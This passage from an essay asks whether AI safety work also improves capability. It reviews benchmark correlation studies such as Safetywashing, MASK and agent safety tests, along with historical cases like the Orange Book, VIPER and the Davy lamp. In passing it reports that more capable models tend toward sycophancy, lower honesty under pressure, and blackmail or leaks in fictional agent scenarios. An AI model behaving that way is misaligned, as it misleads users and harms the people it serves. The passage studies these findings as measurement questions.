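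Potts, by contrast, says that a list of improvements that came from interpretability could be very long, and includes H3 and attention sinks. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Potts counts any careful study of how networks behave, including informal analysis by engineers, while the sceptics mostly mean the reverse-engineering that safety researchers do. Interpretability in the broad sense has clearly influenced widely used models, but the best-documented contribution of the narrower kind is the renewed interest in recall tests. Potts also says he cannot yet point to a success for interpretability in safety, and recommends that the field diversify away from safety.

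As in the dispute over credit for RLHF, the harm from publishing depends on how soon others would have made the discovery. Withholding the induction-heads paper would probably have delayed H3 only slightly, because the recall task was already public and H3's designers had commercial and scientific reasons to study the weaknesses of models that need less compute. A finding that others were unlikely to reach soon would be riskier to publish, and its authors would have a better claim to have caused whatever followed.

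## How safety scores track capability across AI models

Another way to look for a link between safety and capability is to compare many finished models and see whether the safest are also the most capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in *Safetywashing* (2024). They suspected that many safety tests mostly measure capability, which would let a developer train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety.

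### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 open chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They then compared capability with safety in three steps:

1. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to the same average and spread.
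2. They combined each model's results into one capability score, a weighted sum of the 12 columns. The weights are the table's first principal component, which means they spread the models as far apart as possible. This one score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the table.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety test, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

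The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 100 percent, unrelated rankings give about 0, and opposite rankings give −100 percent.

Suppose four models take two capability tests and two safety tests:

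| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −1.5 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 40 | −1.1 | 35 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0.6 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 2.0 | 45 | 80 |

The truthfulness test ranks the models in the same order as the capability score, except that C and D are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is $1 - 12/60$, or 80 percent. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards), they add up to 10 and the correlation is 0. Truthfulness seems to track capability while jailbreak resistance does not, but four models are far too few to tell, since a random ranking would reach 80 percent or more one time in six.

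### What tracked capability

Two of the tests measure alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, an AI model grades conversations, and in Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. MT-Bench scores had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability, and Chatbot Arena scores had a 62.1 percent correlation. Pairs of capability tests correlated at 67.5 percent on average, so Ren and colleagues concluded that preference tests are very similar to capability tests.

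That comparison somewhat overstates the similarity, because a test usually correlates more strongly with a combination of many tests than with any single one. The 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 83 percent with the capability score, though this is slightly inflated because the score includes them. By this standard, MT-Bench still looks like an ordinary capability test, but Chatbot Arena's correlation only matches the lowest of the 12.

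Other safety tests varied enormously. In this table, a positive figure means that more capable models got safer scores:

| Area | Test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | ETHICS: recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Ethics | Sycophancy: not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, when the text contains the answer | 76.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, when it does not | −37.3% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs: avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
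| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Robustness | ANLI: tricky questions collected in advance | 81.5% |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Misuse | WMDP: lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

More capable models tended to know more about ethics but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Scores on tests of knowledge generally tracked capability, unlike scores on tests of behaviour, though Ren and colleagues warned against relying on this distinction without measuring. The misuse result is almost true by definition, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. Among image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, those more accurate on ordinary pictures tended to be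 less resistant to attacks (a correlation of −41.8 percent).

The two calibration results (which are correlations with accuracy on a knowledge test) show how a safety measure can contain a capability measure. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, on which lower is better, has two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

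Here $c$ is the model's confidence and $p_c$ is how often it is right at that confidence. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, while another is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for both. The second part is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better score. Using only the first part, as the RMS calibration error does, removes most of the correlation.

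### Mutual benefit or mislabelling

Around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. One explanation is that safety and capability work help each other. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Ren and colleagues called a strong correlation "a good outcome" if the test measures something that matters for safety, because larger models will then solve much of the problem. They credited preference training with making larger models produce less toxic output, which had been hard to achieve through pretraining. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation with capability was −25 percent for pretrained models and 55 percent for chat models, so post-training may have turned capability into an advantage for safety.

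The other explanation is that many "safety" tests were capability tests under another name. Psychologists call this mistake the jangle fallacy. For example, Ren and colleagues counted GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a safety test in one version of their paper and a capability test in the other. They also criticised Google DeepMind for reporting the easier half of BBQ as a safety result, even though that half only checks whether a model can find an answer in a text.

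If this explanation is right, some well-known cases of safety work improving performance are mislabelled. The best-known result of preference training is that people preferred InstructGPT's answers, and Chatbot Arena measures the same kind of preference. Ren and colleagues also objected that "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge, had become a name for step-by-step feedback that raises mathematics scores. OpenAI's experiment with process supervision fits this description. The team trained a reward model on feedback for every step but measured success only by how many final answers were right.

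The mislabelling argument undermines the claim that safety and capability improved together, because the evidence that safety improved may be a second measurement of capability. It does not rule out a safety demand. Christiano and colleagues recorded their safety motive in 2017, and a demand can lead to a general advance even if the demand is not met. The argument is most damaging when research counts as safety work only because a safety team did it, which Ren and colleagues call "safety by association", since such work may never have been a response to a safety demand.

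Neither explanation fits every test. The Brier score clearly includes a measure of accuracy. Preference tests measure both competence and consideration, since people want both in an answer. But some of the best pretrained models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, which suggests that its scores depend more on competence.

### Why a correlation cannot show that safety work helped

Newer models usually have more computing power behind them and more safety training, so safety training and capability would rise together even if safety training did nothing for capability. A reader raised this problem in response to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), an online summary of the study. Adamk, who co-wrote the study, agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal link and might not hold for later models.

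A low correlation is also poor evidence that safety work did not help. If preference training made every chat model more capable by the same amount, comparing those models with one another would not reveal the benefit. To measure it, researchers have to train the same model with and without the technique, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports tests of ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, general knowledge scores had a correlation of 0.84 with cultural sensitivity and −0.47 with the success rate of attacks. These correlations shrank to 0.23 and −0.03 after the researchers removed the average for each model and each language, so the original figures mostly reflected models and languages that did better or worse overall. Removing the averages also removes real differences between models, so this result does not refute Ren and colleagues.

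### How far to trust the figures

With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0 to 70 percent. Even that range assumes the models are independent, but eight of them belonged to one family, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40 percent low, but this uncertainty means that their cutoff cannot separate tests whose correlations are close to it.

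Some results also changed sign between the two versions of the paper. MACHIAVELLI uses text adventure games to test whether a model seeks power or behaves unethically. Its three correlations were between −46 and −53 percent in one version and between 46 and 55 percent in the conference version, which concluded that more capable models seek less power. The sizes are so similar that one version probably reversed the scale. The correlation for the harder half of BBQ went from −37 percent with 26 chat models to 29 percent with 22. The correlation for pretrained models hardly changed, so the choice of chat models may explain the reversal, but so could a difference in scoring.

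Another reader of the online summary pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much a score rises. If the weakest model scores 90.1 on a safety test, the strongest scores 90.9, and the rest fall in order between them, the correlation is 100 percent. But nobody could credibly present such a small gain as a great advance in safety. Adamk accepted this and said the paper could have made the point explicitly.

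### Newer models and better tests

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a repetition on newer models. It covers 53 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, and uses the 48 of 56 tests that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, whether positively or negatively, with capability tests than with other kinds of safety test. The average difference was only 4 percentage points, so this is modest support for the mislabelling argument. The difference was 6 points among models released since October 2024, which suggests that the pattern is not confined to old models.

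Desai and colleagues found clearer evidence of mislabelling in BBQ. One typical question mentions that a man and a woman go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated 15 points more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Developers were still relying on BBQ after the 2024 warning. It was the only bias test that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

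Refusals can also change what a test measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions about dangerous knowledge that Desai and colleagues asked it, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. This made the model look less knowledgeable, and therefore safer, than its general ability would suggest. If more developers trained their most capable models to refuse such questions, the strong negative correlation for misuse could weaken or even reverse.

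Some newer tests measure safety separately from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs are true, from honesty, which is whether it states those beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute correlated 87.3 percent with accuracy but −59.9 percent with honesty. An older test such as TruthfulQA could have counted the gain in accuracy as progress in truthfulness and missed the decline in honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to choose harmful actions, reports a correlation of only about 10 percent between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings.

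Researchers have also begun to test agents, which use tools and carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared agents' safety with their scores on two knowledge tests. Knowledge had a correlation of 60 percent with success at customer-service tasks, but −44 percent with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −16 percent when they expanded the comparison from 21 models to 40. They also found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −64 percent across seven models, but it vanished when they tested 18. Among random groups of seven drawn from those 18 models, a quarter had a correlation of at least 50 percent, positive or negative.

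Agent tests can also score incompetence as safety. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models tested, had the best safety score. On such a test, more capable models can look more dangerous even if they are no more willing to cause harm.

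After adjusting for capability, as measured by knowledge scores, Wang and colleagues found that a model's developer accounted for about 34 percent of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57 percent in resisting jailbreaks. These estimates rest on a few models from each of seven developers, but they suggest that developers' choices affect safety in ways that capability scores don't measure. They don't show whether the choices that made a model safer also made it more capable.

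## Strict demands that produced no general advance, and the selection of cases

Lists of safety breakthroughs usually leave out projects that worked under a strict demand but produced nothing useful to anyone else. A few of these projects are well documented.

### The Orange Book

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for judging the security of commercial operating systems. The problem was that military users with different security clearances wanted to share a computer. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, traces the project from its origins in the late 1960s and counts the evaluations completed up to 1998:

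| Class | What it required | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design follows the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof that the design follows the model | 4 |

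Systems in class B1 and above use labels to enforce two rules. A user with a Secret clearance cannot read a Top Secret file, and a program that handles Top Secret data cannot write to a file that less trusted users can read. Without the second rule, an enemy could plant a program that copied secrets into such a file.

Even A1 required a proof only of the design, not the code. Early drafts had a higher class that required proof of the code, but there were probably fewer than 200 specialists at the time, and each could verify perhaps two to six lines a day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed between 33 and 100 years to verify a 50,000-line program.

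The Orange Book's planners expected companies to start at C2 and move up to higher ratings. Only four of the 76 evaluations reached A1, and some products appear in the table more than once because their makers had several versions evaluated.

### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, tried to reach A1 with a security kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel divided one machine into several simulated machines, each of which could run an ordinary operating system at its own level of secrecy. Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but customers did not begin full trials until late 1989. The trials went well, and the builders believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990, before they had finished its formal specification.

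Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that too few people would buy it. He and his colleagues gave several reasons:

- The VAX model it ran on was by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones.
- To save time, the engineers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, and potential customers complained.
- Customers had largely moved from shared computers to individual workstations.
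- US export controls on highly secure systems would have obstructed sales even to close allies.

Some members of the team thought there were enough customers, and Lipner was defending his own decision. But other companies had similar trouble. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at most 5 percent larger than for a B3 system, so the company did no more formal proofs.

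Proof and evaluation took years in these projects, so the products were expensive and out of date when they reached the market. Government buyers who had asked for strong security then waived the requirement and bought something cheaper, which left even fewer customers to share the cost of the next secure system.

The programme also held back the proof tools it paid for. Researchers had to convert approved tools to run on Multics, an older shared system, just as other programmers were moving to individual machines. Export controls then limited who could use the tools. Stephen Walker, who had started the programme, complained that the government was smothering technology it should have promoted.

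The lower evaluation classes had more influence. The government required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems by 1992, and most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated. Features that C2 required are now common, though Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway. He thinks the programme's costs outweighed its benefits and that it diverted researchers into "blind alleys". One of these was the system of labels, which commercial customers did not want. A naval experiment found that a message system based on the same security model was almost unusable.

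### What had been proved about VIPER

The British Ministry of Defence wanted a microprocessor whose behaviour was completely predictable. Its research laboratory at Malvern designed VIPER, a deliberately simple chip for uses such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, where a mistake could kill people. A 1988 advertisement promised buyers a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it."

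The designers had described VIPER at four levels. The top level gives the effect of each instruction, the "major state" level breaks each instruction into stages, the block level shows the main parts of the chip, and the gate level gives the detailed circuit. A complete proof would have connected the top level to the gates. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, examined the connections for NASA:

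- *Top level to major states.* Avra Cohn of Cambridge University proved this connection in the proof assistant HOL. The proof took six months and more than a million steps.
- *Top level to blocks.* Cohn worked out what the block model does for each type of instruction, but did not finish proving that the results match the top level.
- *Blocks to gates.* The designers simulated the circuits with more than 6,000 input patterns, but never proved that these covered every case. They checked the arithmetic unit only in eight separate slices.

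The completed proof was long, but it did not examine VIPER's arithmetic unit. Cohn explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the top and major-state levels represent the unit with the same formula, so the proof would have succeeded even if VIPER added numbers wrongly. Cohn also points out that the chips were already in production when the Cambridge work began. The proofs found errors in the formal descriptions, but none had reached the chips.

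Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified." The project leader, John Kershaw, agreed in a foreword to their report that the proof was incomplete, but he was confident in the design because of informal arguments, simulation and tests of actual chips.

In May 1991 a defence minister told Parliament that nobody had found an error in VIPER's design and that it was the best microprocessor available for safety-critical work (Hansard, 1991). He also said that the ministry was not using it in any of its own safety-critical systems. He declined to say more because of legal proceedings. Charter Technologies, which sold development tools for VIPER, had sued the ministry over its claims. Hansard records that the company was in liquidation by June. No court ever ruled on what counts as a proof. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw the dispute as a sign of fundamental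 disagreement about that question.

VIPER had a well-documented demand but almost no users, so it was not a general advance. It may still have helped verification tools a little. Cohn's work on VIPER was an early large test of HOL, and showed that HOL badly needed a library of theorems about binary arithmetic. Intel and Amazon later used HOL Light, a relative of HOL.

### The miners' safety lamp

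A safety demand can also lead to an advance that doesn't clearly make anyone safer. In 1812 a gas explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys. The disaster prompted a campaign for a lamp that would not ignite the gas, and by the end of 1815 Humphry Davy and George Stephenson had each designed one. Davy surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze. Gas could pass through the gauze and burn inside the lamp, but the metal carried away so much heat that the gas outside did not catch fire.

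Historians generally agree that the lamp let mine owners work deeper and gassier seams. Owners could also return to old workings and remove the coal pillars that miners had left to hold up the roof. In 1835 a parliamentary committee reported that accidents in the mines of Northumberland and Durham had killed 447 people in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it.

Deaths therefore rose by 20 percent, but the industry was growing too. If the number of miners grew by more than 20 percent, each miner's risk fell. The early records are too incomplete to show whether it did, and other factors besides the lamp also affected the number of deaths. A strong draught could blow the flame through the gauze, and a single broken wire could make a lamp dangerous. Critics also accused owners of relying on lamps instead of paying for better ventilation.

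The lamp largely meets the criteria for a general advance, because the safety demand came first and an owner who wanted only more coal had good reason to buy one. But the miners may have gained little safety, because the owners used much of the extra margin to work in more dangerous places. The same could happen with AI if developers responded to better safeguards by giving their systems riskier work.

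### Did software need proofs?

Some computer scientists doubted that it made sense to demand proofs of programs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians do not trust a theorem just because it has a written proof. They discuss the proof with colleagues, simplify it, and use the theorem in other work, which exposes mistakes. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because they are long and dull. If a programmer submitted 300 lines of code and got back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED", they thought the message would give little reason for confidence. They also expected the specifications of real programs to be as complicated as the programs, and the programs to change too often for proofs to keep up.

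Much of this objection does not apply to later verified systems such as seL4 and CompCert, because software checks their proofs and people only have to scrutinise the specification and the assumptions. But De Millo and his co-authors were right for a long time that verification was difficult in practice. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes formal methods as only now recovering from decades of neglect and a reputation for taking too much time and requiring a doctorate.

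Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program proofs, wrote in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) that he and other researchers had expected large unproved programs to fail far more often than they did. He explained that companies had improved reliability by ordinary means, such as careful management, design reviews, heavy testing, and programs that check for errors as they run.

Hoare thought research on proof had influenced practice indirectly, through better programming languages and clearer ways to structure programs. If so, some of the general advance came from people who studied how to prove programs correct, even though most programmers never proved anything. The same history suggests that customers can get a good deal of reliability without demanding proof, which makes it harder to claim the demand was necessary.

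### How selection works

Suppose engineers carry out 1,000 projects under strict safety or verification demands, and 2 percent of them lead to general advances. A writer could fill a persuasive essay or even a book with those 20 successes and never mention the other 980 projects. If the success rate were 20 percent, there would be 200 successes, and a writer with room for 20 would probably pick the most impressive. Readers would see 20 successes in both cases, even though the success rate differed by a factor of ten.

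Even an accurate success rate for projects with a strict demand has to be compared with the rate for similar projects without one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 projects with the demand lead to general advances. True accounts of those 20 successes don't show whether such projects succeed more often than others. If 10 of 1,000 similar projects without the demand lead to general advances, projects with it succeed twice as often, but if 40 do, projects with it succeed half as often.

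Successes are easier to find than failures. Companies seldom publish accounts of products they have cancelled, and some, such as Amazon, choose which projects to describe. People also research the origins of famous inventions more than those of a product that sold 30 copies. If safety was one of an inventor's five motives, a later writer looking for safety breakthroughs will find it and may give it all the credit.

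Failures can also be selected to fit an argument. The VAX kernel and VIPER are easy to study because their builders and critics published so much about them, and a writer who wanted to show that strict demands are useless could find many similar cases. Such cases show that even expensive projects with capable people can fail, but not how common failure is.

### An audit of one list

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* makes much the same argument as the company's essay about clean energy. It lists ten papers whose techniques, it says, improve both alignment and performance. This is how the ten compare, going by AE Studio's own descriptions:

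| Technique | Safety or verification demand? | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| A small model (Aligner) corrects another model's answers | Yes | More helpful, harmless and honest answers |
| A critic model (Shepherd) finds errors in answers | Unclear | Better criticism than from much larger models |
| A model checks each step of its own reasoning | Unclear | Higher accuracy in mathematics and common sense |
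| RLHF with several goals at once | Yes | Better results on those goals |
| Averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF | Yes | Less ability lost |
| A reward model for answers based on retrieved documents | Partly | Fewer false statements |
| Training a model to criticise wrong solutions | No | Better mathematics |
| Right-or-wrong feedback on each step (Step-KTO) | Partly | Better mathematics |
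| Steering a model through its internal features | Partly | More precise control than earlier steering methods |
| A model repeatedly combines and refines its own answers | No | More success at planning |

*Was there a demand before the result?* Three of the ten clearly address alignment, but they mostly improve alignment itself. RLHF with several goals does better on those goals, and averaging only reduces a loss. Aligner comes closest to a general advance, because almost everyone wants more helpful answers. The largest gains in general ability, in mathematics and planning, come from techniques with little or no safety demand behind them. A developer who had never thought about safety would still want a model that checks its work. Counting such techniques as alignment is close to the mislabelling that Ren and colleagues criticised in safety tests.

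*Do people without the demand use it?* AE Studio names no outside users for any of the ten. All ten date from 2023 to 2025, and the essay appeared early in 2025, so others had had little time to adopt them.

Some of the papers compared techniques fairly. The planning method beat simpler methods that used the same amount of computing, and training on criticism beat ordinary training on correct solutions. These results are good evidence that the techniques work, but not that a safety demand led to their development.

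AE Studio doesn't discuss whether self-checking, feedback on each step and repeated refinement would have appeared without safety or verification demands. Most of them probably would have, at about the same time, because companies competing on mathematics scores had obvious reasons to try them.

The F-16 fighter, which gives the essay its military analogy, is better known than the examples on the list, but it is not included because it did not come from a safety or verification demand. Its designers wanted performance, in the form of a plane that would win fights, and it became popular around the world because it was light, agile and effective.

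RLHF is a much stronger case because it passes the first three tests and only the counterfactual is seriously disputed. AE Studio writes that researchers developed RLHF to make models less toxic and dangerous, which is slightly inaccurate because the 2017 experiments involved simulated robots and games.

One of the twelve examples is therefore strong evidence, and it is the one nearly everybody already cites. It doesn't support the essay's broader message to policymakers that "on balance, alignment is not a cost", because judging the balance requires counting the costs and failures too. AE Studio itself expects the "vast majority" of unorthodox alignment ideas to come to nothing, and argues for funding many of them because a few could be very valuable. That is a reasonable case for research funding, and it implies that a list of successes is little guide to the typical project.

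### What a fair study would look like

A fair study would choose projects by their demands, before anyone looked at how they turned out:

1. Researchers collect every contract, standard and grant of a certain kind from a fixed period, such as all those between 1980 and 1995 that required a proof of security. They include the projects that someone later cancelled.
2. They match each project with a similar one that had no such demand, with the same kind of product, starting date, budget and experience in the team.
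3. They define a general advance in advance. One definition might require three organisations without the original demand to be using the result within 15 years.
4. Judges who don't know which projects had the demand decide which results qualify.
5. The researchers compare the two success rates, and also what the projects cost.

Matching would not remove every difference. Organisations tend to set strict demands for their most important projects, which may also get the best engineers. A safer comparison would use a demand that applied to only some projects, for reasons unrelated to their promise, such as a rule covering only contracts signed after a certain date. Galasso and Luo's studies of medical devices come close, though they counted patents and new products, not uses by people outside the industry.

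General advances are also rare, so the study would have to be large. If 2 percent of projects without a demand and 4 percent of projects with one produced a general advance, researchers would need roughly 1,100 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. There may not be that many well-documented projects. A more common outcome, such as outsiders reusing a project's code, tools or methods, would be easier to study. About 200 projects in each group would be enough to distinguish rates of 10 and 20 percent.

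Lipner's table already has parts of this design. It starts from a demand and counts every completed evaluation, including those of products that hardly anyone bought. But it leaves out projects that ended before their evaluation did, such as the VAX kernel.

*Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) provides unusually good data on the cost of LOCK, a project that set out to meet or exceed A1. LOCK's government contract required detailed records of people's time. To examine the practical effects of high-assurance methods, Smith combined the records from 1987 to 1992 with data on code size and the errors found. LOCK eventually became a product, the Standard Mail Guard. The data cover only one project, and nobody built an unverified LOCK for comparison.

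Donald MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) is the broadest account. MacKenzie, a sociologist, interviewed many of the people who developed and used computer proofs, and he gave the disputes over VIPER and the disappointments of military security as much attention as the successes. This makes the book a good place to find projects that lists of breakthroughs omit. But MacKenzie was studying how people come to trust a proof, so he did not count how many projects produced something that others used, or compare them with projects that did not need proof.
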